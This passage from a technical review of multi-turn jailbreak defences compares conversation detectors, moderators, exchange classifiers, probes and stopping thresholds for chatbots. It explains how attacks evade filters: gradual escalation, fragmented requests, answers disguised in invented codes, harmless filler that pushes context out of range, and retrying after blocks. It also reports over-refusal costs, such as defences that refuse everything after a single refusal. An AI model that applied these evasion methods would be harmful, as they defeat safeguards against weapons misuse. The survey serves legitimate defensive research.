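The test resembled the training data in several ways. According to the benchmark's list of sources, the researchers generated 3,211 of its 5,856 attacks (55%), and the training set covers the same strategies. The harmless conversations in both sets come largely from the same four public collections. Hu and colleagues carefully removed duplicates, including any test conversation that shared its first or last user message with a training conversation. Still, they describe the test as out-of-distribution, which seems to overstate how much it differs from the training data. They give no separate results for human-written and generated attacks, and no attacker tried to adapt to the detector.

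The detector's 2.8% false refusal rate comes from scoring each conversation once, at the end. In live use, it would score a conversation after every user message, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. Even at 2.8%, most flags would be wrong if attacks are rare. Among 10,000 harmless conversations and 10 attacks, the detector would flag about 280 of the harmless conversations and 9 of the attacks, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

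The detector also reads only the latest 24 messages of a conversation, or about twelve exchanges. This limit mattered little in the test, where conversations averaged 9.3 messages, but an attacker could use harmless filler to push the opening out of range. Scoring after every message would partly solve this, because the detector would read the opening while it was recent, but it would still never read the opening and the ending together. The limit of 256 tokens per message creates a similar gap inside long messages and answers.

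Hu and colleagues also found that the detector concentrated on the first few messages in harmless conversations but gave more weight to later ones, particularly the user's, in jailbreaks. They interpret this as a learned sensitivity to escalation. Length could explain part of the pattern, however, because many of the harmless conversations in the benchmark are short and have few or no later messages.

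### When more text weakens the signal

The results for GradSafe, the gradient-based detector from the previous section, suggest the opposite. Sheta and colleagues moved a fixed-size window along the user's messages, leaving out the chatbot's answers. They scored the text in each position and gave the conversation its highest score. The table shows the AUC for separating attacks, either human-written MHJ conversations or successful Crescendo attacks, from real harmless conversations in WildChat. The models named are the ones whose gradients GradSafe used.

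| User messages scored together | MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | MHJ, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, adding history made the detector worse at finding MHJ attacks. This was true even in conversations with at least seven user messages, where the AUC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the full history. The earlier score of 0.98 against machine-written harmless conversations came from the three-message window.

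Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. GradSafe measures how closely the gradient of a text points in a known unsafe direction, and harmless text adds components that point elsewhere. Suppose the unsafe direction is (1, 0), one suspicious message has the vector (1, 0), and each harmless message has the vector (0, 1). Joining texts does not literally add their gradients, but addition shows the effect. With three harmless messages, the sum is (1, 3), and its cosine similarity to the unsafe direction is

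1/√(1² + 3²) = 0.32

The suspicious message alone scores 1, so a filter that takes the highest single-message score still finds it. That filter fails when each message is harmless alone and only the combination is suspicious.

Attack conversations seem to contain many turns that a detector could ignore. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, removed one earlier turn at a time from successful attacks and had the guarded model answer the final message again. The attack still worked in 52.9% of cases. This test probably underestimates how many turns matter, because two turns that serve the same purpose would each look unnecessary when the other remained. Even so, a detector that weights every turn equally will put much of that weight on turns that contribute little.

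Dilution does not explain everything in the table. On Qwen, the full history gave the best result, although no setting was much better than guessing. Dilution alone explains the Crescendo column even less well, since the single messages carried no useful signal to dilute. Adding more of the user's neutral questions made the attacks look even more harmless than ordinary traffic. The harmful content was in the answers, which the detector did not read.

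### Llama Guard 3 with and without history

A filter that does read the answers showed a similar effect in another test, so not reading them cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues' Conf-Guard study, which is mainly about setting a threshold for stopping conversations, tested two versions of the smallest Llama Guard 3 model (one billion parameters). One judged each turn alone, and the other also received the earlier turns. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the threshold allowed 5% false refusals. In half of the test sets, the researchers had instructed the guarded model to comply, to isolate the filter's contribution.

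| Attacks | Guarded model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Gemini | Told to comply | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Written by Gemini | Default | 22.6% | 60.6% |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | Told to comply | 28.4% | 59.1% |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | Default | 22.1% | 42.8% |
| Written by humans (MHJ) | Told to comply | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Written by humans (MHJ) | Default | 40.7% | 37.2% |

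Including the conversation history made the filter much worse on all four sets of machine-written attacks but made almost no difference on the human-written ones. The apparent improvement in the last row comes from three of 86 conversations, and the change in the row above it comes from one of 89.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the pattern. Dilution may be the cause, or so small a model may handle long inputs badly, in which case a larger version might benefit from history. Results from their other filters also suggest that access to history does not guarantee a good result. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which received the earlier turns, let through more attacks on each of the six sets than WildGuard, which judged each turn alone.

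### Why training may reconcile the findings

The detector that gained from the full conversation was trained to compare messages, whereas GradSafe was not trained on conversations and Llama Guard 3 was used as released. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, since a detector trained this way can learn which messages to weight more heavily. If a network in the example above gives the suspicious message a weight of 0.9 and the three harmless ones a combined weight of 0.1, the weighted average is (0.9, 0.1), and its cosine similarity to the unsafe direction rises from 0.32 to 0.99. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues' detector lost 16.5 percentage points of detection when they replaced its learned weights with a plain average.

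Other differences could matter too. The two-level detector reads all the answers except the latest one, while GradSafe was given only the user's messages, and Hu and colleagues tested on data much like their training data. Adapting a detector to conversations also won't always help. When Sheta and colleagues built GradSafe's unsafe direction from multi-turn attacks, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the original. That trial used only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, so it is weak evidence either way. A better test would be to train two detectors on the same conversations, one with history and one without, and compare them on attacks from a different source.

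For now, an operator should not assume that passing the full history to an existing filter will improve it. Keeping the single-message score and adding a separate score for the conversation is safer, because harmless history then cannot hide an openly harmful message. The second score adds its own false alarms, so the operator needs to set both thresholds together.

### Moderators that reason about the conversation

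A moderator is a separate language model that reads the conversation and writes a judgment before the guarded model answers. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues built one called STREAM (*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, 2025). Human annotators labelled the attack intent and severity of each turn in 2,177 conversations, and a larger model wrote explanations for their labels. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on this data. When STREAM detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message and leaves the response to the guarded model.

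The table shows attack success rates against GPT-4.1. The untrained moderator is the same small model before the researchers trained it.

| Moderator | Crescendo | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 62% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76% | 58% | 98% |
| Untrained small model | 82% | 58% | 98% |
| STREAM | 18% | 14% | 90% |

All the moderators read the conversation and could add a warning, so the difference between the last two rows is good evidence that training matters. The benefit of training also carried over to an unfamiliar attack to some extent. The training conversations came from known attack methods, including ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful topic through people or things connected with it. The researchers don't name Crescendo as a source, but STREAM still sharply reduced its success rate.

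The moderator barely affected X-Teaming, in which several language models plan an attack together and revise it as the conversation develops. The average reduction of 51% that Kuo and colleagues report therefore includes a near-total failure on one of three attacks. The results also depend on the guarded model. With o4-mini behind the same moderator, Crescendo still succeeded 48% of the time. These figures count an attack as successful only if the judge placed the answer at the most harmful of ten levels, so an answer that was merely quite harmful counted as a successful defence.

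STREAM has some downside for ordinary users. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM, possibly because of unnecessary warnings on exam questions. Kuo and colleagues call the capability comparable and report no test of over-refusal, so an operator would have to run one to measure this effect.

### Adding up risk without training

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, tried to get the benefit of history by giving a language model separate instructions for separate judgments, with no further training. One judgment rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5. Another decides whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and a third whether the last answer could help someone do harm. THRD combines them into a score

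F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

where R is the risk of the current message and H is a penalty based on the other two judgments from the previous turn. If neither of them found a problem, H is 0. The formula gives history the most influence when the current message looks harmless. With H = 2, for example, a message rated 1 gets a score of 3, while a message rated 5 stays at 5. THRD adds a further penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2, answers under safety instructions between 2 and 3.5, and refuses above 3.5.

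THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate on a set of harmful tasks from 100% to 4.0% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% against Llama-3-8B. When the researchers removed the judgment of history on Llama, the success rate rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. Removing the rating of the current message instead raised it to 25.4%. Both kinds of evidence were necessary, which supports keeping them as separate scores. The order of the earlier messages mattered much less. In a test with another attack, shuffling them raised the success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama.

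THRD added about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama on a single consumer graphics card, mostly to analyse the history. Faster hardware would reduce the delay, but each message would still need several language-model calls.

XSTest results may understate how often THRD needlessly refuses messages in longer conversations. On this set of harmless single prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose only from 9.6% to 12.4% with Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% with Llama. But single prompts can't test the effect of THRD's rule that after one refusal, it refuses everything that follows. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, this rule would raise the share of refused messages in ten-message conversations from 1% to 5.3%.

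The benefit of this rule was fairly small. Removing it raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama from 1.6% to 5.2%. Ma, Xu and colleagues say the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose chatbots. An operator could instead lock a conversation only after repeated refusals, but the researchers did not test that version.

### Training the guarded model to assess intent first

The guarded model already reads the whole conversation to answer it, so developers can train it to judge the user's intent at the same time. This avoids running a second model, but it only works for developers who can train the guarded model.

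In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from an earlier finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If a long conversation leads the model to begin in a helpful tone, the rest of the answer tends to continue the same way. They therefore trained models to begin with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse before writing the answer.

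The model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The researchers knew which training conversations were attacks, so they could reward correct decisions by comparing the model's label with the known one, without using another model as a judge. They gave no reward for an empty answer, because otherwise the model could have gotten rewards by writing "refuse" and nothing else.

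Averaged over five test sets, the share of unsafe answers fell from 40.1% to 9.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.9% to 6.6% on Qwen3-8B. Most of the drop on Llama came from the training, since the instructions alone only lowered the share to 33.7%. On Qwen, the instructions alone lowered it to 28.2%, slightly more than half of the total drop. On the human-written MHJ attacks, 41.5% of the trained Llama model's answers were still unsafe.

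The trained models also refused many more harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals doubled on Llama and more than tripled on Qwen. On XSB, another test of over-refusal, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% on Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% on Qwen. A chatbot that refuses over half of the harmless requests in such a test would frustrate people who work with sensitive subjects, though the paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest.

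Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, largely avoided this cost. Before each answer, their model works through these steps:

1. It lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, choosing from eleven kinds, such as claims of authority and gradual escalation.
2. It makes the best case that the user's intent is harmless and the best case that it is harmful, and scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
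3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers fully at a score of 1 or 2, answers with limits at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

TRACE reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks against Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9% to 14.5%, while a multi-turn version of Llama Guard 3 reduced it only to 55.1%. With TRACE, Crescendo's success rate fell from 74.2% to 14.2%, and X-Teaming's from 90.8% to 20.8%. Two attacks that the researchers held out of training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, so the model had learned more than the attacks in its training data.

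| Method | Guarded model | XSTest refusals before | XSTest refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| THRD | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| THRD | Llama-3-8B | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ShallowDefend | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend | Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| TRACE | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% | 6.4% |

The TRACE figures count every answer that did not fully comply, and the studies used different judges, so the changes within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. ShallowDefend and TRACE still differ greatly, and the harmless training data may explain part of the difference. ShallowDefend's harmless conversations came from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written dialogues on everyday subjects. Miah and colleagues added 600 conversations that sound dangerous but are harmless.

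Their intermediate results fit this explanation. After the first stage of training, which used only attacks and ordinary conversations, the model complied fully with 85.8% of prompts in PHTest, a larger set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. After the second stage, which included the 600 added conversations, it complied fully with 93.0%. The training method also changed between the stages, so the new data may not explain the whole improvement. Developers therefore need harmless examples that are hard to tell from attacks both when training a model and when setting a threshold.

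The tests behind TRACE's low refusal rate do not include harder cases, such as a nurse who asks ten increasingly specific questions about overdoses. PHTest and XSTest contain single prompts, and the study's ordinary multi-turn conversations covered subjects that were not sensitive.

The reasoning also takes time. TRACE generated an average of 251 tokens of reasoning before answering each turn of an ordinary conversation, and 521 during attacks. At 100 tokens per second, an ordinary user would wait an extra 2.5 seconds for every answer. Miah and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the format might try to manipulate the written assessment.

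An unrelated method by He and colleagues, published a few months earlier, is also called TRACE. It mainly trains automated attackers, and it estimates how much each turn contributed to an attack's success. He and colleagues then reused these estimates to train guarded models to respond while the risk is still developing, and they report a better balance between safety and usefulness. This is promising for defenders because most training methods reward only the final answer, which gives the model little information about when it should have detected the risk.

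An operator who reaches the guarded model through another company's API cannot use either kind of training, but can use a trained detector, a moderator, or both. If both are used, the detector could score every conversation and the slower moderator could read only the flagged ones. If the detector flags 2.8% of harmless conversations, the other 97.2% would avoid the moderator's delay. However, any attack the detector misses would never reach the moderator. If the detector catches 92% of attacks and the moderator catches 90% of those it receives, together they would catch about 83% (0.92 × 0.90). The operator could catch some of the missed attacks by lowering the detector's threshold, since a false alarm at this stage delays the reply rather than blocking it.

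## Judging the answer together with the prompt

In the successful Crescendo attacks that Sheta and colleagues read, the harmful content was in the model's answers. An output filter would check those answers, but some answers can be understood only together with the prompt. Suppose a member of the reading club tells the chatbot to call each suspect by the name of a flower, then asks who did it. The answer "the tulip" gives away the murderer. An output filter that scores the answer by itself has only the name of a flower to score, and an input filter doesn't receive the answer at all.

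An exchange classifier judges the answer, as the model writes it, together with the prompt. Much of the public evidence on this design comes from Anthropic, which first built separate input and output filters, studied how attackers got around them, and then replaced them.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The filters that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 target instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. One rule permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, while another forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turned these rules into training data as follows:

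1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts or wrap them in known jailbreaks.
3. An automated attacker adds new attacks, some of them spread over several turns.
4. The researchers mix in ordinary harmless texts to keep false refusals down.

They then trained an input classifier on prompts and an output classifier on answers. The output classifier learned to predict from a partial answer whether the complete one would be harmful.

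The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

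However, the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, with smaller classifiers and new rules, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The human testing was of the prototype, so the 2025 results do not show that a single filter both held up against human testers and kept refusals low.

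One participant appeared to find a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error, so testers need to attack the deployed system.

### Requests in fragments and answers in code

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described the successor. Further testing had found two kinds of attack on the separate filters.

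In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a longer harmless text and has the model put them together. This resembles a decomposition attack, except that all the pieces can arrive in one message. The input classifier processes the pieces before the model has assembled them.

In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals innocent names. A filter can undo some disguises, such as a standard text encoding, without seeing the prompt, but it needs the prompt to interpret a code the user invented.

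Such disguises make the model less capable. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions while applying two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model kept about a seventh of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second. Because the two results differ so much, a determined attacker could probably find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

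### Replacing two filters with one

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone. As the guarded model writes, the classifier scores the answer in small batches of tokens, using the conversation so far as context. It caches its computation on the earlier text, so it does not reprocess the prompt for each batch.

Judging the prompt and answer together has two advantages over using separate filters. The code and the coded answer appear in the same text. And when a model reassembles a fragmented request, the result often looks like a cipher, which the classifier has learned to block. The researchers did this without new training, by giving the answers as well as the prompts to their existing input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5.

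The change increased computation by 50% because a Haiku-sized model, rather than a smaller one, now had to process every answer.

### Screening everything cheaply

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller classifier screens all traffic at a low threshold and passes anything suspicious to the larger one, which makes the decision.

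If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f × c₂

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier's compute per exchange is c₂ = 1, the average total is 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, so reducing its compute would save more than escalating less traffic.

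The measured saving over the single exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4. But a newer large classifier and a more efficient serving system account for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. An operator who adds a cascade to an otherwise unchanged system should expect a saving closer to 1.8.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2025, with a first stage that detects a sensitive topic such as biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

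### Reusing the guarded model's own computation

A linear probe is cheaper still. While the guarded model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t contains the activations from all layers at token t, W contains the weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

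A single odd token can produce a high score, so Sharma and colleagues average the scores of the last M tokens during training:

s_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

They used M = 16. Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2 each. That token alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average score is (8 − 30)/16 ≈ −1.4, which gives about 20%. In live use, the system replaces this average with a running average that requires storing only one number.

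The training labels create another problem, since each one describes a whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to forbidden content. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers therefore weight each token's contribution to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

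L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(s_t))

w_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ exp(s_u/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The sum in the second line runs over all token positions u. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The setting τ, which the researchers kept at 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

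Suppose three positions in a harmful answer have smoothed scores of −3, −1 and 4. Their weights are 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992, so classifying the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest score, so a confident false alarm adds a large penalty. This suits a filter that stops the whole answer after one flag.

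The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made it worse, as did reading fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which could be a serious problem for a chatbot that serves researchers. Nobody had designed the stored attacks to fool a probe, so the 1.4% figure is weak evidence of how often attacks designed to do so would succeed.

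### The final combination

The production system runs the probe on everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, it combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of 0 the answer would continue. The combination works better than either part because the two make different mistakes. On red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. The researchers chose the mixing weights for this comparison using the test data, which makes the result look slightly too good, but equal weights did almost as well.

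The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. In the cost formula, c₁ is now close to zero and f is 0.055, so the average cost falls from 0.433 to 0.055. This matches the eightfold saving that the researchers report over the cascade without a probe.

Operators without access to the guarded model's activations cannot use the probe, but the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade need only the text.

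### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. The table gives compute relative to the separate filters.

| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
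|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rate appears to halve with the exchange classifier, but the counts are small. Together, the first two systems had 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries. If they were equally robust, the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries would produce 15 × 226/921 = 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but red-teamers found 2. Chance alone would produce 2 or fewer about a quarter of the time. The rate in the last row is even less certain. With one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, its 95% confidence interval reaches 0.028 per thousand,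 above the measured rate for the separate filters.

Pooling the three systems that judge exchanges gives somewhat better evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all the systems were equally robust, the expected number would be 12.4, and a count as low as 8 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes equal conditions, but for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Some of these changes help attackers, while others may discourage them from reporting partial successes.

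The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of effort. Participants made about 198,000 attempts on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two per minute. By then, Anthropic had stopped deducting queries from participants' credits. If that led people to send more queries per idea, the vulnerability rate would fall even if the filter hadn't improved.

Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find against the exchange classifier than against the separate filters, which is consistent with the rates, though there were again few cases. Four attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

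Sharma and colleagues report that no attack in the bounty programme got the cascade to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model, which is a harder standard for the attacker than half the detail. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A low count from a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled and well-equipped attacker can do.

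The researchers compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but most of that improvement came before the change in design. Their own rebuilt version of the separate filters already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in robustness. The researchers could calculate compute use directly, and there is no sign that the system using the least compute is easier to break than those using more.

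### Stopping the answer that completes the task

An exchange classifier still looks for harmful content in an answer. In a decomposition attack, each answer may be acceptable even when judged with its prompt, and the harm comes from the answers together. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built TurnGate, a monitor that looks for the first answer that, combined with earlier ones, would give the user everything needed for a harmful goal.

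TurnGate reads the earlier conversation, the new message and the answer that the guarded model proposes to send. Let x_t be all of this text at turn t, and let Suff(x_t, g) be 1 if it contains enough information for a capable person to achieve the goal g. The closure turn is

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(x_t, g) = 1

and if no turn meets the condition, t* is infinite. At the closure turn, TurnGate should withhold the answer. Blocking earlier interrupts a conversation that may be harmless, while blocking later is useless because the user already has the information.

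The closure turn depends on the guarded model's answer. If the reading-club chatbot replies that the novel never accounts for eleven o'clock, the conversation has revealed nothing. If it fills in the missing entry, that answer is the closure turn. The user's messages are the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only those messages cannot tell the conversations apart. THRD, the scoring method by Ma and colleagues, evaluates each answer too late to help, because the user has already received it and the verdict is used at the next turn.

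Shen and colleagues generated training data with an automated attacker that tries different lines of questioning and backs up when one fails. After every answer, an automatic evaluator checked whether the attacker had enough information, and the first turn when it did was labeled the closure turn. The data cover chemistry and cybersecurity, with 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless conversations that use similar technical terms. The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the correct decision at each turn. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for letting earlier answers through and for blocking at the closure turn. The penalty for blocking early was smaller the closer the block came to that turn.

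The table shows results for conversations based on requests that the researchers kept out of training. A missed attack is one that the monitor blocked too late or not at all.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks missed | Blocked early | Blocked at closure turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reads answers | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
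| GPT-5.2, reads only user messages | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Small model trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of attacks in time, about half of them before the closure turn and the rest at it. Reinforcement learning cut the share of missed attacks by 20.2 percentage points. Early blocks account for 13.1 of those points, so the model learned mostly to intervene sooner and only partly to find the right moment. Blocking early hardly matters for safety, but it matters more for users whose harmless conversations look like attacks. TurnGate blocked 16.6% of such conversations in the test. The rate on everyday traffic would probably be much lower, since the test conversations were deliberately made hard to tell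 from attacks.

The results support training on turn-by-turn labels more clearly than they support reading the answers. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it read the answers than when it saw only the user's messages, but it also blocked fewer harmless conversations, and the two versions had different instructions. The main comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained without the answers, which would directly test whether reading them helps.

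The attacker in these tests could not respond to a block. When Shen and colleagues let it go back and try another route, it succeeded against TurnGate on 26% of tasks after one round of five attempts and on just under 68% after five rounds. TurnGate still did better than the alternatives, one of which let through about 77% after five rounds. But a monitor that keeps no record of blocked conversations lets the attacker try again, and fixing this may require monitoring many interactions at once.

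TurnGate also misses more attacks on subjects it wasn't trained on. It missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity. For chemistry attacks, misses rose from 11.8% when it was trained on chemistry to 41.2% when it was trained on cybersecurity. Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, but an operator would need new training data for each kind of harm. Because TurnGate judges a finished answer, the chatbot also cannot show its text as it writes, although it can with Anthropic's exchange classifier.

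### Misuse filters in late 2026

Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate came from filters for one narrow group of dangers, while the filters on its stronger models also cover cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at its launch in June. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% because it is an upper limit and counts sessions, each of which can contain many queries. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly.

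False alarms also became less harmful, because when a filter flags a query, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5. A user with a harmless question gets a somewhat worse answer, which is usually better than a refusal. The fallback only makes sense if the weaker model's answer would not be dangerous.

Anthropic then tightened the filters in one respect and loosened them in another. After a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on the models, Anthropic brought the models back on July 1 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack, and new attacks could do much better. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August,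 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If such a large cut was safe, most of the earlier blocks had probably stopped legitimate work.

A more capable model makes each missed attack more dangerous, so the operator has more reason to set a stricter threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes this trade-off. Because the model was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin and accepted that the filters would block some harmless uses. The filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

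Anthropic also relies on access controls. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mythos lets specialists avoid false alarms that no threshold could remove without also letting attackers through.

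By the end of November, these measures were no longer enough for Anthropic's next releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that models already on sale remain available.

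## Setting the threshold at which a conversation is stopped

A conversation-level detector returns a new score after each message, and the operator has to decide how high the score may go before the system steps in. The error rate for single messages is a poor guide to this decision, because false alarms add up. With independent errors, a 1% rate per message interrupts 9.6% of harmless ten-message conversations, as calculated earlier, and for 20 messages the share rises to

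1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

To bring this share down to 1%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per message.

Errors are seldom independent, though. A nurse who asks about overdoses may set off the filter four times in one conversation. At a false alarm rate of 1% per message, a 20-message conversation has an average of 0.2 false alarms. If these come in groups of four, they affect 5% of conversations instead of the 18% expected if they were independent, but they keep affecting the same kinds of user.

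Counting conversations instead of messages removes the need to guess how errors cluster. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define a false alarm as a harmless conversation that the monitor flags at any point. To set a threshold, the operator records the highest risk score in each of n harmless conversations. If a threshold would flag k of them, the method accepts it only when

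(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

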